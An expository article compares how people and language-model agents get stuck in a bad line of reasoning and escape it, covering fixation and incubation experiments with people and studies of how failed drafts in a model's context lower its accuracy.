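# Fresh starts in problem solving: how people and language-model agents escape a bad line of reasoning

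## What being stuck means, and what a fresh start changes

In problem solving, a fresh start is a deliberate break with a line of work that has stopped producing results. The solver may leave the problem alone for a while, discard the current attempt and begin again, describe the problem in other terms, or give it to somebody else. For more than a century, mathematicians and psychologists have written about how people make such breaks. Fresh starts are now relevant to large language models too, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. These models work on hard problems for hours at a time and sometimes repeat the same steps without making progress.

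### A person and a machine, both stuck

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled spending fifteen days trying to prove that a certain family of functions could not exist. He worked for an hour or two a day, trying many combinations, and got nowhere. Then one evening he drank black coffee, which he did not usually do, and lay awake while ideas collided in his head. By morning he had established that a class of these functions, which he later named Fuchsian functions, does exist. More skill would not have helped him during the fifteen days, because the claim he was trying to prove was false.

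The machine example comes from *Claude's Cycles* (2026), by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Take m³ points, each labelled with three numbers between 0 and m−1. Three one-way arrows leave every point, and each raises a different one of the three numbers by 1, with m−1 wrapping round to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once, and to find a recipe that does this for every m above 2. Knuth had worked on the problem for several weeks when his friend Filip Stappers gave it to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. About an hour later, on its 31st exploration, Claude found a recipe that works for odd m.

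Claude did worse when m was even. On the first try it seemed to get stuck, and by the end it could no longer write and run its own test programs correctly, so Stappers stopped it. He tried again for about four hours. This time Claude built part of a construction, added a search program to patch the rest, and spent the last stretch mostly on making the search faster. But a faster search could still only find solutions for one value of m at a time, and the task was to find a general construction for all of them. Claude had noted this limit of search after exploration 25, while working on odd m. Knuth does not record whether that note was still available to Claude when it turned to even m.

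### Impasse and fixation

An impasse is a state in which a solver has no new move to try, or keeps repeating moves that fail. Fixation is a state in which an earlier idea, method or attempt keeps constraining the solver's later thinking. Fixation often leads to impasse, but either can occur alone. A solver who lacks a necessary fact can reach an impasse without being fixated, and a fixated solver can keep working for a long time without any sign of being stuck.

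Comanici, Bieber, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, describe a case of busy fixation. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had set up Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. To get past a thirsty guard, the player has to buy him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea instead. The original game contains no tea, but the model had evidently picked up the remake's version in training, and it spent many hours looking for the item because there was always another place to look.

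### How a language model comes to read its own mistakes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it reads its context, which is all the text it has before it when it produces its next word, including its own earlier output. From this it computes a probability for every token it could write next, picks one, adds it to the end of the context and starts over. In symbols, the probability of a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is the product

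p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". The numbers inside the model that turn a context into probabilities are its parameters. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same while the model works. So anything the model has found out about the present problem has to sit in the context.

A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers. It serves as scratch paper, so results and mistakes on line 3 are both still available on line 30. The model can write underneath that a line was wrong, and good models often do, but the wrong line stays in the context and continues to affect the probabilities of what the model writes next.

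An agent is a language model that acts as well as writes. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, passes the model's commands to some environment (a computer, a website, a game) and pastes the results back into the context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the loop as

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ).

Here Cₜ is the context at step t, aₜ is the action the model takes, oₜ is the observation that comes back, and ⊕ means that the harness appends the pair to the transcript. The formula has no term for removing anything, so if the action was bad, its exact wording becomes part of the input to the next step, along with the error message. The full sequence of reasoning steps or actions in one attempt is its trajectory. Designers keep failures in the trajectory because error messages contain useful information. But keeping them causes contextual drag, the tendency of a failed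 attempt in the context to make similar errors more likely in the next one.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, liken this to fixation in people. In their account, an early idea makes related ideas more likely because the model conditions on it, much as one association prompts the next in human memory. If a model is asked for ten fitness products, a first idea about a device that tracks progress may lead to a series of ideas about sensors and analytics. The comparison is reasonable as a description of behaviour but weaker as a claim about causes. Psychologists explain part of human fixation by inhibition, in which recalling some items makes related ones harder to recall, and it is not obvious what in next-token prediction would correspond to that.

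### Kinds of fresh start

A restart is a new attempt with some or all of the earlier trajectory removed from the context. It is the most drastic of several remedies for a stuck model. The remedies differ in what they remove and what they put in its place.

| Kind | What goes | What comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Break | Attention to the problem, for minutes or weeks; in a person, also some memory of the failed attempt | Rest, other activity, and whatever the solver meets in the meantime |
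| Full restart | The whole trajectory | Nothing except another try at the original problem |
| Truncation | Everything after a chosen point in the trajectory | A new continuation from that point |
| Restart with a hand-off note | The trajectory | A short text or set of files with chosen results from the old attempt |
| Reframing | The old description of the problem | The same problem in different terms, so that different moves become visible |
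| Opposite attempt | The assumption that the claim is true | A serious try at proving its negation, or at finding a counterexample |
| Another solver | The first solver's habits, and also the trajectory unless somebody passes it on | Different knowledge and perhaps a different first move |

A pause alone has no effect on a language model. If the harness waits a week between two tokens, the context and parameters stay the same, so the next-token probabilities do too.

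A full restart discards useful work along with mistakes. Stappers had to restart Claude several times when it stopped on random errors, and some of the earlier search results went missing. He had told it to update a file called plan.md after every run, but had to repeat the reminder after every two or three programs. A hand-off note like this preserves errors as well as results. The Pokémon agent worked from such notes. After every 100 turns, the harness replaced the record of moves with a summary, and after every 1,000 turns it condensed the summaries again. Comanici and colleagues report that once a false belief had got into the summaries and the list of goals, it could take a very long time to undo. They call this context poisoning.

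Truncation requires judging where the attempt went wrong and removing the work after that point. Going back to an earlier idea doesn't require removing anything. At exploration 30, for example, Claude returned to a solution that a search had found at exploration 20, found a pattern in it, and had its recipe one step later. The explorations in between stayed in its log, including one that had ruled out a whole approach.

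The same session contains a clear reframing. At exploration 15, Claude sorted the points into m layers by the remainder when the sum of a point's three numbers is divided by m. Every arrow raises that sum by one, so every arrow leads from one layer to the next, and the problem becomes choosing a rule for each layer. The final recipe uses exactly these layers, but Claude needed sixteen more explorations to find it.

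Poincaré's sleepless night amounted to an opposite attempt, although he does not say that he set out to make one. A recent example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős made a conjecture about it in 1946, and on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a counterexample (Quanta Magazine, 2026). According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, human experts had largely agreed with Erdős and had put more effort into proving the conjecture than into disproving it. This suggests that the direction of effort mattered but does not settle the point, because the model also used ideas from a distant part of mathematics, and people who had tried to disprove the conjecture without those ideas might well have failed too.

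Another of Erdős's problems, about primitive sets, was solved after a new solver took it over. A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Erdős gave each set a score and guessed that the highest possible score drops to exactly one as the numbers in the set grow without limit. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, who had proved a related conjecture of Erdős's in 2022, tried this one and got stuck. In 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got a proof. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and that they "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". According to Physics World, the wrong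 turn was to start from Erdős's own formulation in terms of probability, which the model did not do. Because the new solver also brought a new framing, this case can't show which of the two made the difference.

Knuth's even case ended similarly. Two days after Stappers's second try, Ho Boon Suan in Singapore got code from a different model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which produced the tours for even m from 8 upwards. GPT-5.4 Pro then proved the code correct. These examples are all successes because problems on which the second solver also failed usually don't get articles.

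### What a person can let go of, and what a model can

A person cannot delete a memory at will. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment by Galinsky and others in which people borrowed from examples they had seen, even after being told not to. Trying to keep an idea out of mind can keep it active. But over a week, a solver forgets details, sleeps, reads something, talks to a colleague, and comes back to the problem slightly changed.

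An engineer can delete any part of a model's context, and no trace of the deleted text reaches the next attempt. But the same model reads the new context, because its parameters do not change between sessions. (Companies do release new versions, and some products save notes from one session to the next, but those notes are simply more context.) In Gumaan's tests on small models, deleting the failed action and retrying produced more exact repetition than any other arrangement in the study. The harness had restored the context that led to the failure, and a model that always picks its most likely token will write the same thing whenever it reads the same context.

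For people, the hard part of a fresh start is forgetting the last attempt, while for a model it is making the next attempt different. Most systems pick tokens with some randomness, so a second attempt can differ from the first, but it may not differ by much. Deng and colleagues note that when a model is asked for fitness products in a hundred fresh sessions, the same needs and types of product keep coming back. Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to how often a leading model would repeat itself. Whatever the model's size, a restart can undo harm that came from the context, but it is likely to bring back a bad idea that came from training.

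### Where the ideas come from

In Poincaré's best-known story, he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, on an excursion that had made him forget his mathematics, and suddenly saw that the transformations behind his functions were those of non-Euclidean geometry. He allowed that rest might simply refresh the mind, but thought it more probable that the mind works unconsciously during it. He insisted that such work produces results only after days of conscious effort, and that the results need checking because the feeling of certainty is sometimes wrong. The English social psychologist Graham Wallas set out four stages in *The Art of Thought* (1926): preparation, in which the solver investigates the problem from all sides; incubation, in which the solver does not consciously think about it; illumination, when the "happy idea" appears; and verification, when the solver tests it. Ritter and Dijksterhuis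 (2014), in *Creativity*, point out that the idea sometimes arrives before any incubation, so the stages do not follow a fixed sequence. Psychologists have since run experiments to test whether incubation, a period away from a problem after working on it, helps. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, in a 1945 essay on invention in his field, defended Poincaré against those who attributed discovery to pure chance, and argued that the unconscious both forms combinations of ideas and selects among them. In the same year, George Pólya's *How to Solve It* offered more practical advice, such as restating the problem or solving a related one first. Computer scientists came to restarts independently. They noticed that a randomised search program can take vastly longer on one run than on another with the same problem, so stopping a long run and beginning again with new random choices can save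 time. Restart theory is the study of when to do so.

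## Why people get stuck and what a break does for them

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published an experiment with imaginary water jars that researchers still use to produce fixation in the laboratory. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe one of its problems. Three jars, A, B and C, hold 21, 127 and 3 units of water, and the volunteer has to measure out exactly 100. The way to do it is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

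127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100, or B − A − 2C.

More problems follow in which the numbers change but the same rule works. A later problem has jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The rule still gives the right answer, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20. But 23 − 3 is also 20, so A − C solves the problem in one pouring. Most people who have practised the long rule keep using it. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, quotes Luchins's finding that college freshmen gave the long solution 77% of the time on the first two problems that allowed both.

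Using the long rule here is not much of a mistake. As Shulman pointed out, a person who has learned it can apply it in a few seconds, and looking for something shorter might well take longer. The next problem in the series is better evidence, because it looks like the others but the rule fails. In the *Mind the Trap* version of the task, for example, the jars hold 14, 39 and 8 units and the target is 6. The long rule gives 39 − 14 − 8 − 8 = 9, while A − C gives 14 − 8 = 6. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that many of Luchins's participants called a problem of this kind insoluble. A control group that saw only this problem solved it quickly. Luchins named the effect *Einstellung*, German for a mental set. It is a form of fixation in which the earlier idea is a method that has worked.

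Luchins believed that one practice problem had as much effect as many. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, checked this with 81 undergraduates, who solved between 0 and 40 practice problems before the test.

| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed either | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
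| Solved the problem that only the short method solves | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two problems that allowed either | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Students preferred the old method after a single practice problem, but losing the ability to find another took much more practice. Nearly everyone with ten or fewer practice problems could still find the short method when they had to, while more than half of those with 40 could not. The groups were small, and the trend in the middle row is barely statistically significant (p = .048, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about one time in twenty). Students' speed increased with practice along with their rigidity. Those with five practice problems averaged 41 seconds on the last one, and those with 40 averaged 18 seconds.

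People stick more to a familiar method when they are hurried. Shulman reports that Luchins's participants kept to the long rule more under time pressure, and that the psychologist Milton Rokeach found more rigid answers among people who had less time between seeing a problem and writing down a solution. A short delay may therefore make solvers less likely to stick with an old method, even if they keep working on the problem.

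Luchins built the habit in a few minutes, but people also bring habits with them. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, which *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making* retells, the solver has to fix a candle to a wall using a matchbox and a box full of tacks. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People find this very hard because they see the box as a container, not a possible shelf. Psychologists call this functional fixedness, meaning that an object's usual use blocks other uses. A rule learned ten minutes ago may fade over a coffee break, but a lifelong habit of using boxes as containers will not. The difference is roughly like that between a language model's context and its training.

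### What chess players look at

Strong chess players can get stuck much as people do on the jar puzzle, which suggests that inexperience and lack of interest don't fully explain the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed players a position with two ways to win and asked for the shortest. One was a smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every good player knows. The other was less familiar and took three moves. All the players soon saw the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Half of the International Masters found the three-move win, as did 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the lowest of the three ranks. The researchers then showed the players who had missed it the same position with one black bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them then found the three-move win.

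Bilalić and colleagues used chess ratings to estimate the size of the effect. They showed weaker players only the version with the bishop moved. Players two standard deviations above the average for all chess players solved it 63% of the time, those one standard deviation above solved it 13% of the time, and average players never did. The researchers matched these rates with those of the stronger players on the original position and concluded that the familiar idea had lowered the stronger players' performance by about three standard deviations, a gap in skill at which the better player almost never loses. International Masters, who are five standard deviations above average, did about as well on the original position as players two above average did on the modified one. The estimate is rough because one of the three matches pairs two groups that both scored zero.

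The familiar idea also slowed players after it had stopped working. Players who had first struggled with the original position took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, while equally strong players who came to it fresh took 37 seconds. The fresh players were faster even though they had spent less time with the pieces.

The researchers then tracked the eyes of two new groups of Candidate Masters. Those who saw the original position again missed the shorter win, and again said that they had looked for one. But their eyes kept returning to the squares that matter for the smothered mate, and spent little time on those that matter for the shorter win. Those who saw the altered position divided their attention about equally at first, then turned to the squares for the shorter win shortly before they announced it. Eye movements alone can't establish the cause, because a player who has no second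 idea has little reason to look elsewhere. Moving the bishop provides stronger evidence, because it removed only the first idea. The eye-tracking shows that the players were wrong about their own search, since they sincerely believed they were considering alternatives.

The pattern also appears outside chess. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* cites eye-tracking research on the water-jar task, in which people who never changed method kept attending to the elements of the old solution.

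Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, independently repeated the chess work with 17 experts and 17 club-level novices. In one problem, the familiar move was good but not the best, and 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. Those players kept looking at that part of the board throughout, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away. In three other problems, the familiar move was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. People seem to find it harder to abandon a first idea that is good enough than one that plainly fails, at least when they have the skill to see the failure. This finding needs more support because the comparison included only one problem in which the familiar move was good, but it is consistent with how the Candidate Masters recovered once the bishop had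 moved.

### Whether breaks help at all

If attention keeps returning to the first idea without the solver noticing, trying harder may not help much, but leaving the problem might. For a long time the evidence for this was a collection of famous stories. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, notes that Poincaré wrote his account nearly thirty years after the events. Several other famous stories have proved false, including those of Coleridge composing *Kubla Khan* in a dream and Kekulé discovering the benzene ring in one.

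In the standard experiment on incubation, one group works on a problem, does something else for a set time, and then returns to the problem. A control group spends the same total time on the problem without a break. In one such experiment, the first group worked for five minutes, did another task for five minutes, and then worked for five more, while the control group worked for ten minutes. Some researchers instead give people many small problems and then present the unsolved ones a second time. This looser design makes it harder to separate the effect of the break from the effect of a second try, unless a control group gets the second try without the gap.

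Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, pooled 117 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis, which is a statistical summary of many experiments. Such a summary needs a common unit, and the usual one is

d = (average score with a break − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores.

Gilhooly gives the average effect of taking a break as d = 0.29, a modest benefit. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a break did better than about 61% of those who worked straight through, compared with 50% if breaks had no effect.

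Breaks helped more with divergent tasks, which ask for many ideas (such as uses for a brick) and have no single right answer, than with word or visual puzzles. The benefit was also larger when people had worked longer before the break. People gained most when they spent the break on something undemanding, rather than on a demanding task or doing nothing.

Averaging many experiments doesn't remove bias in which ones get reported. Ritter and Dijksterhuis cite an earlier review in which 29 of 39 experiments found a significant effect, and mention other experiments, such as Olton and Johnson's, that found none. The small size of the effect is a reason to be careful with that count. An experiment needs roughly 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.29, the average that Sio and Ormerod found, and many experiments in this field have had a few dozen. With 30 people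 in each group, only a difference of about d = 0.52 or more counts as significant, so any significant result from a study of that size will be nearly twice that average or larger. If journals prefer significant results, the published record will exaggerate the effect. A small positive effect is still the best reading of the evidence, but individual studies with dramatic results deserve some suspicion.

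### Four explanations

Psychologists have four main explanations for why a break might help. The mind may keep working on the problem outside awareness, the wrong idea may fade, the solver may just have been tired, or the solver may come across something during the break that suggests the answer. These explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Should a break help before any work has begun? | What should work best in the break? |
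|---|---|---|
| Unconscious work | Yes | An easy task that draws on different abilities from the problem |
| Forgetting the wrong idea | No, because there is no wrong idea yet | A task similar to the problem, which should interfere more with memory of the wrong idea |
| Recovery from fatigue | No | Rest, or a task unlike the problem |
| Chance cues | Only if a useful cue turns up | Anything that brings the solver into contact with new material |

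Before testing any of these, a researcher has to rule out the possibility that people keep consciously thinking about the problem during the break. If they do, they should do worse on the task that fills the break. Gilhooly and his colleagues checked this in two experiments. People who did anagrams or mental rotations (judging how a shape looks when turned) during a break did no worse on them than people who did only those tasks, and in the second experiment they did better on the rotations. People who worked hardest on the filler task also gained no less from the break. Gilhooly considers it safe to rule out conscious work during the break. That seems fair for short laboratory breaks filled with a task, but it doesn't follow for unsupervised breaks of several days.

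Recovery from fatigue is also a poor explanation for why breaks help. Ritter and Dijksterhuis describe an experiment in which Benjamin Baird and colleagues asked people for unusual uses of common objects, then gave them an undemanding task, a demanding task, a rest, or no break. Afterwards everyone worked on the old objects again and on some new ones. People improved most after the undemanding task, more than after rest, and only on the old objects. Recovery from fatigue should have helped with the new objects too, since they required the same abilities.

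Chance cues work when an experimenter supplies them. Suppose a solver needs one word that goes with *ship*, *outer* and *crawl*. Ritter and Dijksterhuis report, from the same review of 39 experiments, that encountering *space* during the break helps a great deal, while encountering *ocean* or *floor* can do harm. But cues are not necessary for a break to help, since laboratory breaks work even when people spend them on tasks such as mental rotation, which are unlikely to contain a clue. Cues may matter more outside the laboratory, where a break lasts longer and the solver reads, travels and talks to people.

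### Forgetting the wrong idea

Most work on forgetting uses word puzzles like the one above. In experiments from 1991, Smith and Blankenship used puzzles with misleading words that push people towards wrong answers. *Preventing fixation* (Gauselmann and Tempel, 2024) lists these among several studies in which such words made the puzzles harder to solve, and Ritter and Dijksterhuis count them among the experiments with strong incubation effects. In later work that Gilhooly reviews, Steven Smith gave people word problems with helpful or misleading cues. Those who failed took breaks of various lengths, then tried to recall the cues and solve the problems. After misleading cues, people were more likely to succeed if they had forgotten the cue, and more likely to have forgotten it after a longer break. This is what we would expect if forgetting helps people solve the problems. But it is a correlation,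 and something else might cause both the forgetting and the solving. For instance, a person who has just found the answer may have less reason to remember the cue.

Another experiment in Gilhooly's review casts doubt on the role of time. Segal asked people to find the sum of the areas of a square and a parallelogram lying across it. The puzzle becomes easy once the solver sees the figure as two triangles that slide together into a rectangle. People worked until they felt stuck, then spent 4 or 12 minutes on a crossword or browsing newspapers. The break helped, but neither its length nor the activity made a difference. Segal proposed that turning attention away is enough, and that nothing needs to fade. If that is right, a very short break should work as well as a long one. The result conflicts with Smith's, although failing to find a difference is weak evidence when the effects are small.

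Gauselmann and Tempel instead instructed people to forget. Their 72 participants, German speakers tested online, saw lists of 16 words and were told after each word to remember or forget it. Six words in every list were misleading for puzzles that followed. One puzzle, for example, asked for a word that forms compounds with the German words for *hut*, *food* and *tax*. The answer is *Hund* (dog), but the list contained the German words for *mountain*, *bowl* and *money*, each of which forms a compound with only one of the three. Half of the participants were told to remember the misleading words, and half to forget them. All of them also solved control puzzles for which the lists contained no misleading words.

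The instruction to forget worked. In a final memory test, people told to forget the misleading words recalled 16% of them, against 42% for people told to remember them. The remember group solved 27% of the affected puzzles and 44% of the control puzzles. The forget group solved 37% and 38%, so the misleading words did almost no harm. The gap shrank partly because the forget group scored lower than the remember group on the control puzzles, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing the two groups on the affected puzzles alone shows a smaller benefit, 37% against 27%, but it is still significant (p = .033).

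This is good evidence that people fixate less on a wrong idea when their memory of it is weaker. The experiment didn't test the effect of breaks, though, because it included none and the forgetting took place before anyone had tried to solve anything. Someone who has spent an afternoon on a wrong approach also remembers it far better than they would a word that appeared for one second.

### Unconscious work

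The best argument for unconscious work comes from experiments that put the break before people start on the problem. In this immediate-incubation design, the experimenter explains the problem, gives people another task straight away, and only then lets them begin. They have had no time to get stuck or tired, so if the break still helps, Gilhooly argues, forgetting cannot be the reason. In a 2012 experiment by Gilhooly and his colleagues, people thought of unusual uses for ordinary objects. A break before starting helped, and it helped more than a break in the middle. A meta-analysis of 92 experiments on decisions found a benefit of about 0.22 from a similar delay, on a scale much like d.

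The argument assumes that people don't become fixated while they hear or read the problem, which is open to doubt. In Sheridan and Reingold's chess study, experts took 0.4 seconds on average to look at the corner of the board with the familiar move, and novices took 0.7 seconds. If familiar ideas come to mind that fast, somebody who hears "uses for a brick" has probably thought of building a wall before the instructions end, and a few minutes of anagrams could help by letting that thought fade.

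A second line of evidence concerns what people do in the break. If the mind keeps working on a verbal problem in the background, a verbal task should interfere and a spatial one should not. If the break works through forgetting, the verbal task should help more, because similar material disrupts memory more. Gilhooly, Georgiou and Devery tested this in 2013. People worked on a verbal or a spatial creative task and did anagrams or mental rotations in the break. The spatial break helped more with the verbal task, and the verbal break helped more with the spatial task. This is evidence against the forgetting explanation. Whether it is also evidence against the fatigue explanation depends on whether people worked on the task before the break, and accounts differ. According to Gilhooly's review, they had not, so they would have had no fatigue to recover from. Ritter and Dijksterhuis describe the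 same experiment as having five minutes of work before the break. In that case, a spatial task may have rested the verbal abilities that people had been using.

Even those who believe in unconscious work do not think it proceeds like conscious work. Nobody can multiply 364 by 279 without holding the intermediate results in mind, and Poincaré had already observed that unconscious work never delivers the result of a long calculation. Gilhooly suggests a simpler process, in which the goal stays weakly active in memory after the solver turns to other things, and activity spreads from it to associated ideas. When it reaches an idea that fits, the idea and the goal strengthen each other until both become conscious. He adds that this account suits small tasks that draw on a lot of general knowledge, such as finding uses for objects, and needs more work before it can cover insight puzzles or large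 real-life problems. This is a serious limit for a solver stuck on a wrong proof, because the experiments that best support unconscious work mostly use tasks with no right answer and no misleading approach to escape.

Macchi, Turco and colleagues (2026), in *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, tried to observe unconscious work directly on a puzzle of the second kind. One box contains two white balls, another contains two black balls, and a third contains one of each. Three labels describe these contents, but each is on the wrong box. The solver has to find out what every box contains by drawing as few balls as possible. One ball is enough if it comes from the box labeled "black and white". If that ball is white, the box must hold two white balls, and the contents of the other two boxes follow by elimination. People miss this because they think about the balls and overlook the labels.

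Forty participants worked on the puzzle for four minutes, and none solved it. They then did simple sums for eight minutes while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. Another 42 people did only the sums. When the first group returned to the puzzle, 11 solved it. During the sums, the pupils of these 11 had stayed about the same size, while the pupils of those who later failed and those who did only the sums had slowly shrunk. Macchi and colleagues take the solvers' steady pupil size as a sign of sustained mental effort outside awareness.

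The evidence is thin, because the difference between the groups barely reached significance (p = .048) and rests on those 11 people. Pupil size also changes with interest and arousal, and people who stay alert through eight minutes of sums may be better at puzzles anyway. The solvers completed slightly fewer sums than either of the other groups, 211 on average against 219 and 229. This may well be chance, but it would also happen if some of them were consciously thinking about the boxes. The experiment also cannot show that the break helped anyone, because no group worked on the puzzle without one.

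### The cheap necklace

Some of the most striking figures on breaks come from a puzzle that the psychologist Silveira introduced. The solver has to join four chains of three links each into a closed necklace of twelve links. Opening a link costs 2 cents, closing one costs 3, and the budget is 15. The solution is to take one chain apart, which costs 6 cents, and use its three loose links to join the other three chains, which costs 9. The obvious plan is to join the four chains end to end, but that takes four joins at 5 cents each, or 20 cents. People resist the solution because its first step destroys a piece of chain, while the first step of the obvious plan makes half a necklace for 5 cents.

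*Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* (Henok, Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2018) summarises Silveira's experiment. She let people work on a puzzle for a long time, interrupted them with a short questionnaire, and then let them continue at once or sent them away for four hours. Of those who continued at once, 38% solved the puzzle, compared with 81% of those who took the long break. This difference is far larger than the average in Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis would suggest. The overall success rate is also unusually high, since in other studies often fewer than 10% of people solve the puzzle. Henok and colleagues mention the long working time as a possible reason, which would fit the finding that longer preparation makes a break more useful.

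Henok and colleagues ran the puzzle again, with two sessions two weeks apart. Some people worked with pen and paper, and others with real metal chains whose links opened and closed. In their first experiment, 2 of 35 people solved it on paper at the first session, and 12 of 28 solved it with the chains. Two weeks later, those who had failed tried again with the same materials, and 5 of 33 succeeded on paper and 7 of 16 with the chains. Extra time alone might have produced this improvement, without any help from the break, because everyone had up to thirty more minutes to work and there was no comparison group that carried on without a break.

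Their second experiment is more informative because people swapped materials between sessions. Of the 23 people who had failed on paper and came back to real chains, 14 solved the puzzle, compared with only one of the 20 who had failed with the chains and came back to paper. Both groups had the same two weeks for their unconscious to work or their memories to fade, so the difference must come from the materials they returned to. The success rate of 14 out of 23 is also not so far above that of people who got the chains in their first session, which was 26 out of 62 across the two experiments. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be due to the chains. A person handling a chain may open links without a plan and see something new, which fits theories that insight comes from a changed representation of the problem. Real materials don't overcome every kind of fixation, though. Shulman reports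 that when Luchins and Luchins gave people actual jars and liquid, it did little to weaken the old rule.

### Sleep

Sleep is the longest break most people take each day. In the best-known experiment on it, Ullrich Wagner and colleagues trained people to process strings of digits by a slow, step-by-step method. A hidden rule would have let them jump to the answer. Some then slept for eight hours, some stayed awake through the night, and some stayed awake for the same length of time during the day. Ritter and Dijksterhuis report that almost 60% of the sleepers then discovered the rule, compared with 23% of those who had not slept. The daytime group had not lost any sleep, so tiredness can't easily account for the whole difference. But everyone in the experiment already had a method that worked and only had to notice a better one, like Luchins's students on the problems that allowed both solutions,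 so the result is little evidence about people whose only method has failed.

Results are more mixed for puzzles that people had already failed to solve. In another study that Ritter and Dijksterhuis review, people tried a set of word puzzles and returned to the unsolved ones after sleep, after a period awake, or at once. Those who had slept solved more of the difficult puzzles than the others did, but no more of the easier ones. The stage of sleep may matter too. People solved 32% more anagrams when researchers woke them from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, than from other stages. After waking from those other stages, they did no better than during the day. But that experiment measured how well people think just after waking, not whether a night's sleep had freed them from a wrong idea.

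## How a failed attempt in the context misleads a language model

Researchers can measure how a failed attempt affects a language model by giving the same model the same problem with and without the attempt in its context. Any consistent difference in accuracy comes from the added text. Psychologists can't run the same comparison on one person, because they can't make someone forget a wrong idea before trying the problem again.

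### Solving with and without a wrong draft

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, ran this comparison on 8 tasks with 11 reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Three of the models were commercial, from OpenAI and Google, and eight were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Four of the tasks came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. The others covered science, general knowledge, reasoning about code, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. To save money, the researchers ran the commercial models only on the competition problems.

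They first had the open-weight models solve every problem with nothing else in the context. For each task, they picked the three best models and kept only the problems on which those three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. This left 10 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and 653 of 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles. They used the wrong answers as drafts, which were therefore plausible mistakes by good solvers.

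Each model answered each problem 16 times with no draft, 16 times with one wrong draft and 16 times with two. The prompt did not reveal that the drafts were wrong. It told the model to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a full solution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft |
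|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 79.5 | 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 77.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 78.5 | 43.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 78.3 | 41.6 |

A wrong draft in the context lowered most open-weight models' scores by 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics, and often by more on the other tasks. The test used only ten AIME problems, but the results were similar on 653 Game of 24 puzzles. Extra attempts did not make up the loss. With five attempts at each AIME problem, GPT-OSS-20B solved 83% without a draft and 40% with a wrong one. There were a few exceptions, such as HMMT 2024, where two of the weaker models did slightly better with a wrong draft.

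GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less. This is partly because the researchers chose problems that were hard for the open-weight models, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them. GPT-5 solved fewer, and its results were mixed. With a wrong draft in the context, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on AIME 2025 but rose from 76.6% to 77.7% on HMMT 2024.

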